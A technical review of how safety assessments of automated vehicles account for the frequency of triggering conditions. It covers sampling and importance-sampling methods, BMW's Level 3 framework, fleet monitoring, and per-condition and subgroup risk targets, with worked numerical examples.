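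JHP uses the times at which new scenarios turn up during a measurement campaign to estimate the current rate of discovery. New scenarios should become rarer as the campaign continues. The Crow–AMSAA model, which comes from reliability engineering, assumes that the number found grows as a power of the time, $at^b$, so after $n$ discoveries in $T$ hours the current rate is $bn/T$. JHP's report gives no results, but if a hypothetical campaign found 40 new scenarios in 2,000 hours and $b$ were 0.5, the average rate would be one in 50 hours and the current rate one in 100. The campaign would have to reach 8,000 hours for the current rate to fall to one in 200.

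These methods need representative observations and a consistent rule for what counts as a new type. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains. If one analyst counts "wet leaves" and "wet paper" as separate types and another does not, the first will find more types that appear only once. Someone also has to notice the condition, which is why Adee and Gansch had experts examine scenes that were surprising under their model.

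Even a good estimate of the missing share does not give the risk, because nobody knows how dangerous the missing conditions are. The developer that encountered one new condition in 250 hours could meet a limit of one injury in ten million hours only if fewer than one in 40,000 such encounters caused an injury. It would be reasonable to guess that unknown conditions are about as dangerous as those found most recently, but a representative road test provides firmer evidence because it also covers unlisted causes.

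### When the frequencies change

A weight that is accurate when the assessor calculates it can be wrong a few years later. Seasonal changes are the easiest to handle because they are predictable. If the fleet drove its 2,000 hours between April and September, the bound of 0.0015 per hour does not apply to winter, and the assessor needs another 2,000 hours of winter driving to claim the same bound for those months. The assessor also needs separate data for each new region. Hauer and colleagues note that drivers on German motorways must keep to the right where possible, unlike in the United States, and that traffic in Indian cities is much more mixed than in many European city centres.

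Climate change is harder to handle because a long record, which reduces random error, also contains more outdated data. If cloudbursts become 5% more frequent every year, a 20-year average is about 35% below the current rate and a 5-year average about 9% below. For a place that now has four cloudbursts a year, the 5-year record is better, with a typical total error of 23%, against 36% for the 20-year record. For a place that now has one every 2.5 years, the 20-year record is better, with an error of 45% against 68%, because five years would contain only about two cloudbursts.

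Automated vehicles may also change the traffic around them. Werling and colleagues expect that the distribution of hazardous scenarios may shift over time, possibly because of the vehicles themselves. Recordings made before the vehicles are launched cannot show this effect.

According to the University of York's account of testing highly automated driving, it takes 11.6 million km of driving without a collision to support a claim that collisions are 3.85 million km apart on average, and any change to the function or its environment means starting again. Estimating a condition's weight separately from the vehicle's response makes such changes easier to handle, because a software update mainly affects the response and a change in the weather mainly affects the weight.

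Monitoring the vehicles after release can then correct the weights. ISO 21448 requires a process for such monitoring, and according to Betschinske and colleagues, this can include checking whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate. At BMW, a team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet, in which a vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, for example because the driver has not taken over. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in one area, the company uses set criteria to decide whether to shut the system down there immediately. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expectations, but give no figures.

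Monitoring can reveal an error in the estimated rate of a triggering condition much sooner than an error in the estimated injury rate. Suppose that 10,000 cars each drive 200 automated hours a year, or two million hours together. If the assessor estimated 0.0005 falling loads per hour, the fleet should meet about 19 a week. If the true rate is 0.0015, it will meet about 58, and the error will be obvious within a week or two. An injury rate of one in ten million hours would produce one injury every five years, so a threefold increase could go unnoticed for years. Monitoring falling loads works only if the cars record them, including those that they failed to react to.

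## How are the probabilities built into a simulation study?

An assessor can account for the frequency of triggering conditions in three ways. They can sample conditions as often as they occur on the road, simulate each condition separately and weight the results by its frequency, or sample dangerous cases more often than they occur and weight each run to correct for this. If the frequencies are right, all three methods give the same risk on average, but one may need ten times as many runs as another. BMW's published safety framework uses elements of all three.

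### Drawing conditions at their natural frequency

Vehicle A in the earlier fog example meets fog in 1% of encounters and crashes with a probability of 0.02 in fog and 0.00001 in clear air. In the simplest procedure, the simulator adds fog to each run with a probability of 1%. The share of runs that end in a crash then estimates the risk per encounter, which is 0.00021, and the assessor doesn't have to weight the results afterwards. This also works for conditions that tend to occur together if the simulator draws them together, for instance by copying the weather of a randomly chosen recorded hour.

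The drawback is the number of runs. If the crash probability is $p$, the relative standard error after $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of crashes, getting the error down to 10% requires about 100 crashes, which takes about 480,000 runs for vehicle A. Only 4,800 of these runs are in fog, but they produce 96 of the crashes. The other 475,000 produce about five. If a run with rendered sensor data took one minute, the study would take 11 months on one computer.

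### Simulating each condition separately

The assessor can instead choose how many runs to spend on each condition and combine the results with the law of total probability. With 10,000 runs in fog and 50,000 in clear air, the standard error of the weighted risk is

$$\sqrt{0.01^2\cdot\frac{0.02\times0.98}{10{,}000}+0.99^2\cdot\frac{0.00001}{50{,}000}}\approx0.00002,$$

or about 9% of the risk. An eighth of the runs therefore gives slightly better precision than natural sampling.

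The best way to split the runs is to give each condition a number proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For vehicle A, about 14,000 runs in fog and 32,000 in clear air would be enough for an error of 10%. The assessor doesn't know the crash probabilities in advance, but can estimate them roughly from a small first batch of runs.

There is a 61% chance that 50,000 clear-air runs produce no crash. If they do produce none, the 95% upper bound for clear air is 3/50,000, or 0.00006, so the total risk could be as high as about 0.00026.

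Separate results are easy to adapt to another region. In the valley where 5% of encounters happen in fog, the same 60,000 runs give a risk of $0.05\times0.02+0.95\times0.00001\approx0.0010$, with an error of about 7%. The assessor needs no new runs, provided the valley's fog is as dense as the simulated fog and people drive the same way in it. If the fog is denser, the assessor can still reweight the results, as long as the runs covered several densities and the results for each were kept separate.

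Results from natural sampling can also be reweighted if someone recorded the conditions of each run. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, using road tests by the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. A neural network condenses each recorded scenario into 64 numbers, and a second program uses them to predict which of two test periods the scenario came from. Where its predictions succeed, scenarios of that kind are more common in one period than in the other. The researchers then multiply each result from the first period by the ratio of that kind of scenario's shares in the two periods.

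A study used one week's tests to estimate how often an automated vehicle would drive uncomfortably in two later weeks. The estimates were off by 0.96% and 0.50%. Differences between the weeks included more U-turns, more cut-ins by large vehicles and temporary changes to the road.

This works only if the first data set contains every kind of scenario found in the second, and if the vehicle performs equally well in scenarios with similar values for the 64 numbers. The second assumption is harder to defend between regions than between weeks. The program identified the right week only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, but the right region 66.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues consider the differences between weeks suitable for correction, but their method makes no correction when two data sets differ too much. An assessor who adjusts only the share of fog for a new region may therefore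 miss other differences that matter as much.

### Importance sampling

Many test suites include difficult conditions more often than they occur on the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a suite of 1,600 scenarios in which adverse weather has 1.4 times its normal weight and night has 1.25 times. If adverse weather makes up 20% of driving, a factor of 1.4 raises its share of the suite to about 26%. A plain average over the suite would overstate the risk if the vehicle crashes more often in bad weather.

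Importance sampling oversamples in the same way but corrects each result. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of a case $x$ on the road, $g(x)$ its probability in the simulation, and $h(x)$ the outcome, 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $n$ runs is

$$P(H)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the suite with 26% adverse weather, each run in adverse weather would count $0.20/0.26\approx0.77$ times and every other run $0.80/0.74\approx1.08$ times.

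If the simulator changes only the share of fog, importance sampling takes about as many runs as separate simulation. It needs far fewer when the simulator also concentrates on the dangerous cases within a condition. Suppose that all of vehicle A's crashes in clear air happen when the car ahead brakes exceptionally hard, which occurs in one encounter in 1,000, and that vehicle A crashes in 1% of those encounters. If the simulator draws hard braking in half of the clear-air runs, each of those runs has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. In that case, 10,000 clear-air runs will produce about 50 crashes, instead of the 0.1 expected from natural sampling. Together with the 10,000 runs in fog, these runs bring the error of the total risk below 7%, with a third of the runs that separate simulation needed.

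The method can fail badly if the assessor is wrong about which conditions are dangerous. A clear-air run without hard braking has a weight of $0.999/0.5\approx2$, so one unexpected crash in such a run counts as much as 999 crashes with hard braking and would raise the estimate for clear air from 0.00001 to 0.00021. If the simulator never draws such runs, the estimate is too low, and the assessor cannot tell this from the results.

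The cruise control study by de Gelder and colleagues avoids this by using simulations to find the dangerous conditions. From 10,000 natural runs for each type of encounter, the researchers selected the 200 in which the cars came closest to colliding, measured by distance divided by closing speed. They centered a bell curve on each of these runs and drew new runs from the sum of the curves. Since a bell curve never falls to zero, every combination of speed and gap remains possible.

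The study applied this method to speeds, gaps and drivers' reaction times, but not to fog or limited braking. It therefore corrects precisely for simulating too many close encounters, but not for simulating fog in every run.

The correction can only be as good as the distribution $f$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests the method on a car that must brake behind another. Importance sampling converged quickly to a failure probability of 0.00845, the value that 100 million ordinary runs had given, whereas a bound calculated from ordinary samples varied widely. The test used a uniform $f$, which makes every starting position equally likely, so the result is correct for that distribution but is not a failure probability on any real road.

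Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, extend importance sampling to continuous traffic. At each moment their simulator looks for the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger. It scores each possible manoeuvre by multiplying its natural probability by the estimated probability that it leads to a crash. The simulator then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while all others drive normally. The weight of the whole run is the product of the likelihood ratios at all time steps:

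$$w=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$, $u_k$ is what the other vehicles do, $P$ is the natural probability and $q$ the one in the simulation. If a driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulator raises this to once in ten, the ratio for that step is 0.001.

Liu and colleagues assume in this test that the vehicle's own systems work well enough, so $s_k$ and $u_k$ describe only traffic. An assessor could add fog by sampling it at the start of each run and multiplying $w$ by one more ratio. The natural probabilities would also need checking. Traffic recordings contain hardly any crashes, so even a realistic model built from them may produce too few or too many. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. Zhou, Ma and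 colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, doubt that anyone can collect enough data to do this for every kind of driving, and warn that gaps in the data make the estimated crash rate unreliable.

### BMW's framework

Werling and colleagues describe how BMW included such probabilities in developing and approving its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams. They warn that they made their examples somewhat less realistic, especially in the numbers, to keep them clear. The figures below therefore illustrate the method but don't measure the system's safety.

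The analysis begins with a list of hazard scenarios, which deliberately leaves out triggering conditions at this stage. Rain may make the vehicle brake too late, but it does not change what a collision would do to the people involved, and including every possible cause would make the list unmanageable. For each scenario, the team estimates how often it occurs and first assumes that the vehicle always fails. If the risk is negligible even then, the team can stop there. For example, a tree falling just in front of the vehicle would cause about six severe injuries in ten billion hours, and Werling and colleagues accept this risk without simulation.

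Once every 50 hours, the vehicle meets a stopped car that partly blocks the lane. Demonstrating the permitted failure rate of one in two million encounters would take about two million trials without a failure. Werling and colleagues consider this infeasible on a test track, so they build a statistical model instead.

The track experiments described earlier narrow the experts' list of possible influences on detection distance to three: the stopped car's offset, its angle and the vehicle's own speed. Werling and colleagues rely on the principle that a few factors and simple combinations of them usually explain most of a system's behaviour.

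A Bayesian network connects the variables. Offset, angle and speed influence the detection distances of the camera, radar and lidar. These distances, together with speed, braking errors and how far the car protrudes into the lane, determine the collision speed. Collision speed and the masses of the two vehicles determine the probability of injury. Offset, angle and speed affect all three sensors, so the network includes common causes of late detection. A copula fitted to customer data supplies the joint distribution of these three factors.

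The team fits a linear regression to the logarithm of each detection distance, so a change in a factor changes the distance by a percentage. In the example, the factors explain about 48% of the variation. The simulation draws the rest as random noise, independently for each sensor. It models complete misses separately, using 1,000 encounters re-enacted on a test track.

The model treats more than half of the variation as independent noise, which is a weak point. If some of that noise comes from an unscreened cause, such as the stopped car's colour or shape, two sensors may both detect the car late more often than the model predicts. Werling and colleagues have seen such dependence between two errors of the same camera and suggest modelling it with another copula.

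### Why the factors are continuous

The vehicle makes an emergency stop when at least two of its three sensors ask for one. Each sensor asks as soon as it has detected the car and the car is closer than the safe distance

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+vT+m,$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $a$ its braking deceleration, $T$ the reaction delay and $m$ a safety margin. The second of the three requests starts the emergency stop, so the middle one of the three distances decides the outcome. After subtracting the distance covered during the delay and any control error, a distance $d$ remains for braking, and the collision speed is

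$$v_{\text{crash}}=\sqrt{v^2-2ad}.$$

If the expression under the root is negative, the vehicle stops in time. If $d$ is zero or less, it hits the car at full speed.

Suppose the vehicle drives at 60 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s² as in the BMW example, with an invented delay of 0.5 seconds, a margin of 1 m and a control error of 0.5 m. The safe distance is about 29 m. The three sensors detect the car at 40, 25 and 12 m, so the emergency stop begins when the car is 25 m away. About 16 m remain for braking, and the vehicle hits the car at 26 km/h.

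A yes-or-no model would classify the second and third sensors as failed because they detected the car late. With two of three sensors failed, the model would treat the outcome as a collision at 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues keep detection distance continuous because braking after a late detection can still prevent a collision or make it much less severe.

They prefer "influence factors" to ISO's "triggering conditions" for the same reason. A condition that is either present or absent needs a boundary, such as 10 mm of rain per hour, and 11 mm and 50 mm then count as the same condition in the model. With a continuous factor, the assessor specifies how often each value occurs and how much it shortens the detection distance. The simulation draws from a distribution that already includes the condition's frequency, so there is no separate probability $P(T)$ to multiply by.

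### From the samples to a design change

To produce one simulated encounter, the computer first draws the variables that have no causes in the network, then those that depend on them, and so on until it reaches the injury. Werling and colleagues drew 100,000 encounters in this way. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 0.000056 per encounter, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.000011. Multiplying by 0.02 encounters per hour gives

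$$0.02\times0.000056=0.00000112\ \text{per hour},$$

or about one such injury in 890,000 hours.

The relative standard error is about 10%, even though the runs follow natural frequencies and only about six in 100,000 encounters would be expected to cause injury. If the simulation had recorded only whether each encounter caused an injury, the error would have been about 42%. The error is smaller because each simulated collision contributes its probability of injury to the average. However, the interval reflects only the limited number of samples, not errors in the network, the regression or the figure of one encounter per 50 hours.

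The budget in the example comes from human drivers, who cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. The result for this one scenario is about 7.5 times that rate, which Werling and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude over the total budget. They also require the system to be safer than human drivers by an additional factor, so the true excess is larger. A more precise count of encounters would hardly have changed the conclusion. The vehicle would have to meet a partly blocked lane less than once in about 370 hours to bring the risk down to the human rate.

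A sensitivity analysis examines which inputs affect the result most. Plotting injury probability against each variable showed that the vehicle's initial speed dominated. At higher speeds, all three sensors detected the car later and the vehicle needed more distance to stop. With the invented delay and control error from above, a vehicle that detects the car 15 m away just stops in time from 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it hits the car at about 50 km/h. More accurate brake control would have made little difference.

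Werling and colleagues rejected two remedies. Removing the filter that ignores brief changes in the sensor readings would have eliminated much of the delay, but the vehicle would have braked for no reason more often. Reducing the system's top speed would have made it available too rarely. They then found in the customer data that cars block the lane because traffic in the next lane is congested, so they used the limit on how much faster the vehicle may drive than the traffic beside it. They varied this limit slightly and calculated how the risk changed, until the system met the budget. They do not report the risk after the change.

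The frequency of each scenario also determines which improvements are worth making. Werling and colleagues point out that reducing the risk of the most dangerous scenario by 10% can prevent more harm than reducing the risk of a harmless one by 90%. An improvement can also shift risk from one scenario to another. A more sensitive emergency brake reduces collisions with stopped cars, which the vehicle meets once in 50 hours, but may cause false braking at any time.

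The simulation so far uses simple formulas, so a computer can evaluate millions of encounters. Once the real driving software exists, each run takes much longer. At that stage, Werling and colleagues recommend importance sampling or similar methods for rare events. They inject the sampled sensor errors into the simulator's object list.

### What an outsider can check

The framework is good evidence that a manufacturer can include these frequencies without an impossible amount of testing. In the example, 1,000 test-track runs and a large set of customer data replace two million trials. But BMW developed the framework for a system with an unusually narrow domain. A robotaxi that operates in all weather would need factors for rain, fog, darkness and wet roads in many more scenarios, and data on how they combine. Werling and colleagues also say they know of no method that can guarantee a complete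 list of hazard scenarios, even for a traffic-jam system.

An outsider can check the formulas and arithmetic, but not whether the real vehicle meets its budget, because BMW has not published the real list of scenarios, how often each occurs in its customer data, how well its sensors perform or the total remaining risk. Liu and colleagues find that this is common, with several companies describing their safety processes while the public can see few details of their testing. De Gelder and colleagues, by contrast, published the code of their cruise control study, so anyone can repeat the simulations and add a weight for fog.

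Crash records are unlikely to settle the question soon, because severe injuries would be years apart even in a large fleet. Automated driving hours may also grow slowly. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system in the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, although development continues.

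## When can an assessment do without explicit weights?

An assessor can leave out the frequency of a triggering condition when looking for weaknesses, when the risk would be acceptable however often the condition occurred, or when the test runs already contain the condition at its natural frequency. Some researchers also set targets that a system must meet in every condition separately, and ISO 21448 protects road users whose risk an average could hide. These are all good reasons to omit the weight at some stage, but in most cases the assessor still uses the frequency at a later stage.

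### Searching for weaknesses

*Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Philipp and Howar, 2025) uses triggering conditions to find weaknesses in a vehicle's software. The method adds a potential triggering condition to a scenario that the vehicle has already passed. If the vehicle follows a cyclist safely in dry weather but not in rain, the rain caused the failure. If the engineer had instead written a new scenario with both a cyclist and rain, they could not tell which of the two had caused the failure.

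In *Systematic Approach towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a dissertation that includes this work, Zhu (2025) accepts a pairing only if the condition fits the scenario without changing what the other road users do. For example, when the vehicle follows a car along a two-lane road, this rules out roadworks in the lane, which would block the car in front, and a hidden right-of-way sign, because the scenario has no such sign. It allows an oncoming driver to pull out to overtake a stopped car. Of 192 pairings of 12 conditions with 16 scenarios, 94 passed these checks.

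Zhu then tested the Apollo driving software against the overtaking car in the CARLA simulator. In the first run, the oncoming car drove at 9 m/s, and Apollo stopped 16 m away from it. In the second, it drove at 11 m/s, and the gap was 5.6 m. In the third, it again drove at 11 m/s but started 20 m further away, and the two collided because Apollo's vehicle had more time to advance before the other car pulled out. Apollo detected the lane change too late in all three runs, but in the first two it still had room to brake. Zhu concludes that the software should predict that oncoming drivers will change lanes when a stopped car blocks their way.

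None of these steps requires knowing how often drivers overtake like this. Robustness tests don't require frequencies either. In one by Fei and colleagues, a camera model made a vehicle brake for two cars merged into one. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* proposes using the results of such a search in a safety case, as evidence that developers have systematically tested for weaknesses under specific triggering conditions. That claim doesn't need frequencies, but it covers only the testing, not the remaining risk.

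The search also doesn't show which weakness to fix first. Zhu's experts chose the speeds and positions by hand, so one collision in three runs does not mean that the crash probability is a third. Even a well-measured crash probability would not be enough, because some conditions occur far more often than others. A weakness that causes a crash in 50% of encounters with a condition that occurs once in 100,000 hours causes five crashes per million hours. A weakness that causes a crash in only 1% of encounters, but with a condition that occurs once in 100 hours, causes 100 crashes in the same time. A developer who must choose which weakness to fix needs this calculation, unlike one who can fix both cheaply.

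### Assuming that the condition is always present

Let $a$ be the risk per hour in fog, $b$ the risk per hour in clear air and $p$ the share of driving time in fog. Whatever $p$ is,

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b\le\max(a,b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both within the acceptance criterion, the verdict does not depend on $p$. The assessor has to check clear air as well as fog, because a vehicle that slows down in fog may be more dangerous in clear air. With several conditions, every combination that can occur, such as fog on a slippery road, must meet the criterion.

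This is the strongest argument against a general duty to weight, because it is mathematically certain. But few systems will pass such a strict test. If fog takes up 1% of driving time, the vehicle may have to be up to 100 times safer in fog than a weighted assessment would require. Vehicle B in the earlier two-vehicle example has a weighted risk of only 0.00035 crashes per encounter, but it would fail this test at a limit of 0.0005. An assessor could instead assume that fog takes up at most 5% of driving time, but that assumption is itself a rough weight.

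The method is also awkward for momentary conditions. Fog can be present at most 100% of the time, but the number of loads that fall from trucks per hour has no natural maximum. For momentary conditions it can be easier to assume instead that the vehicle always fails, as BMW did with falling trees, so that the assessor needs only the frequency.

Salay and colleagues use a similar worst-case assumption in *The missing link*, in a case study of a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle. They did not measure how often a dangerous series of missed detections ends in a crash, so they set this probability to one. They also assumed a stopped vehicle at every intersection, with intersections 500 m apart. Their upper bound on the crash probability is $2.2\times10^{-7}$ per frame of sensor data. At ten frames per second, this amounts to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126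 hours. Salay and colleagues accept a worst-case value only if the final bound is low enough, and otherwise recommend a tighter estimate, which a developer would clearly need here.

A vehicle that passes with the triggering condition always present has met the criterion, but its residual risk is still unknown. Two vehicles could both pass even if one injures ten times as many people as the other.

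### Runs that already contain the frequencies

Suppose a fleet drives 30,000 hours on representative routes and brakes for no reason six times. Three of these events happen in low sun, which is present for 300 of the hours. Low sun therefore contributes three events in 30,000 hours, or $10^{-4}$ per hour. An assessor who treats low sun separately gets the same result, because

$$\frac{300}{30{,}000}\cdot\frac{3}{300}=\frac{3}{30{,}000}.$$

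The 300 hours cancel. If the assessor multiplied the $10^{-4}$ by the 1% share of low sun again, the contribution would be 100 times too small.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, got the same agreement with real data. They tested a camera-based detector on images from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, and it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%. They then estimated the detection rate for each combination of weather and time of day, and weighted these rates by how often each combination appeared in the data. The weighted average was also 65.3%.

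The two estimates differed only in their stated uncertainty. On the researchers' scale, the weighted estimate's uncertainty was 21 times as high, as if it were based on about 1,150 people. Herd and colleagues consider the simple estimate overconfident because it does not reflect how little data some situations have. Whether it is overconfident depends on the sample. If each person in the images were an independent random draw from real driving, the number detected would follow a binomial distribution and the narrower margin would be correct. The wider margin is more appropriate if customers may drive in a different mix of weather, or if many of the people appear in the same few scenes.

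To show that a test is representative, the developer must compare the share of low sun in the test with its share in customers' driving. That comparison needs the same data as a weight would. A 30,000-hour test also has a 74% chance of missing a condition that occurs on average once in 100,000 hours. A simulation can do without explicit weights only if the engineer draws the conditions at their natural frequencies, which someone must first estimate.

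### Meeting a target in every condition

A developer can require a component to perform well enough in each condition separately. If the component meets this requirement, its average performance is good enough in any mix of conditions, even one where fog is always present. Patel and Jung, in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, investigated how hard it is to show that software for detecting cars in lidar data meets this requirement.

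Their detector combines four neural networks and treats a detection as uncertain if the networks disagree about the position of a car or have little confidence that there is one. It rejects every detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The threshold is meant to keep the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame at or below a set limit. The researchers chose a threshold in one condition, then tested whether it still met the limit in another. They compared near with far distance and clear weather with rain. As a control, they compared two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. Before seeing any results, they set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and two looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

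The outcome depended on what the researchers counted as one observation. Consecutive frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show almost the same scene, so they are not independent. Whole recorded sequences are closer to independent. For a limit of 1%, each condition needs at least 299 sequences to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, even if no sequence contains a wrong detection. The researchers had 150 sequences from nuScenes, of which 24 showed rain in daylight, and 45 from KITTI. When they counted each sequence as one observation, neither dataset was large enough to show that a threshold met any of the three target limits, and no transfer was shown to fail.

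When Patel and Jung counted each frame as independent, which overstates the evidence, they got many more definite results:

- At the 10% limit, some thresholds chosen at near distance failed at far distance, and some chosen in clear weather failed in rain.
- At the 1% limit, no threshold chosen in clear weather failed in rain. One chosen at near distance failed at far distance on KITTI, but in only one of five random divisions of the data.
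- Thresholds that still met the 1% limit in the new condition rejected at least 71% of the correct detections.

The last result shows that a detector can meet this target by ignoring most of the real cars. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects.

In rain, the same threshold let too many wrong detections through, even though the detector's uncertainty distinguished correct from wrong detections about as well as in clear weather. This happened because 42% of all detections were wrong, compared with 33% in clear weather, and the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames. Rainy and clear recordings also differed in location and traffic, so the rain itself may not be responsible.

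Patel and Jung do not estimate how often each condition occurs, because they regard that as part of the safety argument for the whole vehicle. This is an advantage for their test, since a developer can record far more rain than customers would encounter.

Frequencies still matter within each condition. The result for rain applies to customers' driving only if the recordings contain the same mix of drizzle and downpours as customers encounter, and the nuScenes label does not indicate how heavy the rain was. The argument that any mix is acceptable also fails for distance, because one frame can contain both near and far cars. Someone also has to derive the limit from an acceptable rate of injuries, and that calculation needs to include how common each condition is if a developer wants to allow more errors in rare conditions than in common ones.

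Like Herd and colleagues, Salay and colleagues do combine results across conditions. In the case study of the stopped vehicle, they divide the data into crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, and all others. They multiply the upper bound on dangerous misses in each group by its share of the data and add the two products. Crowded scenes make up 3.5% of the data but account for 89% of the combined bound. *The missing link* recommends using such figures to decide where to improve the detector.

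Crowded scenes dominate the total because the researchers had only 67 frames of them, which made the upper bound very cautious. The detector missed the car ahead slightly less often in these scenes (4.5% of frames) than in the others (5.2%). With the same bound as the other scenes, crowded scenes would account for about 4% of the total. The developer should therefore record more of them before changing the detector. A separate pass-or-fail test for each group could have shown the lack of data, but not how much that affected the total.

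### What an average can hide

A correctly weighted average can hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose a vehicle hits one in 100,000 of the wheelchair users it encounters, but only one in ten million other pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the average risk is only about 10% higher than if wheelchair users faced the same risk as everyone else, even though their risk is 100 times as high. More accurate weights would not help, because there are too few wheelchair users to raise the average much.

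The detector that Herd and colleagues tested has a weakness of this kind. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22 people. At its usual rate, it would have found about nine more, which would have raised the overall detection rate by 0.04 percentage points.

Clause 7 of ISO 21448, as Putze and colleagues quote it, also rules out any known scenario that poses an unreasonable risk to specific road users, so a developer can't excuse a high risk to wheelchair users by pointing to a low average risk.

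Frequency still matters under this clause, because risk includes the probability of harm. A scenario in which a collision is certain may carry little risk if the scenario almost never occurs. If frequency were ignored, no vehicle could pass, since any vehicle will hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van two metres ahead.

To assess the risk to a particular group of road users, the assessor needs to know how often its members encounter the triggering condition, which may be very different from the condition's share of all traffic. Suppose the vehicle hits wheelchair users in one of every 10,000 encounters in low sun, and never in other conditions. Someone who commutes by wheelchair at sunrise and meets 200 of these vehicles a year in low sun has an annual risk of about 2% of being hit. A wheelchair user who goes out only at midday has no risk from this cause.

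Averages can also hide differences between driving tasks. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA AI model that plans a path from camera images and explains its decision in words. They altered the images from 1,996 recorded drives in eight ways, including fog, changes in brightness and four levels of random noise. For noise, they looked for the highest level at which the average path error stayed within 15% of the error with clean images.

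Over all drives this level was 50, but it varied with the task. The study also measured how far the altered images moved the planned path. *Lost in Fog* (2026), an earlier study of the same data by the same team, found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed too. The later study sorted these cases into six groups by size and treated the two largest as severe. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

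| Task | Highest tolerated noise level | Runs with a changed explanation | Severe share of those | Severe share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 39% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 70 | 28% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

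A single limit of 50 would be stricter than necessary for four of the tasks, although 70 was the highest level tested and the estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for keeping in lane, for example, runs from 10 to 70. The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than when keeping in lane, but its failures at stop signals were about four times as likely to be severe. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose giving each task both a noise limit and a limit on severe failures.

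They do not say how to derive the second limit from an acceptable level of risk to society, which would require frequencies. The last column gives all eight alterations equal weight, as if dense fog were as common as slight noise, and does not account for how often the vehicle performs each task. Severe failures were nearly four times as common at stop signals as when keeping in lane. But if a vehicle spent ten times as long keeping in lane, and failed at these rates for each minute of driving, lane keeping would produce more than twice as many severe failures as stop signals.
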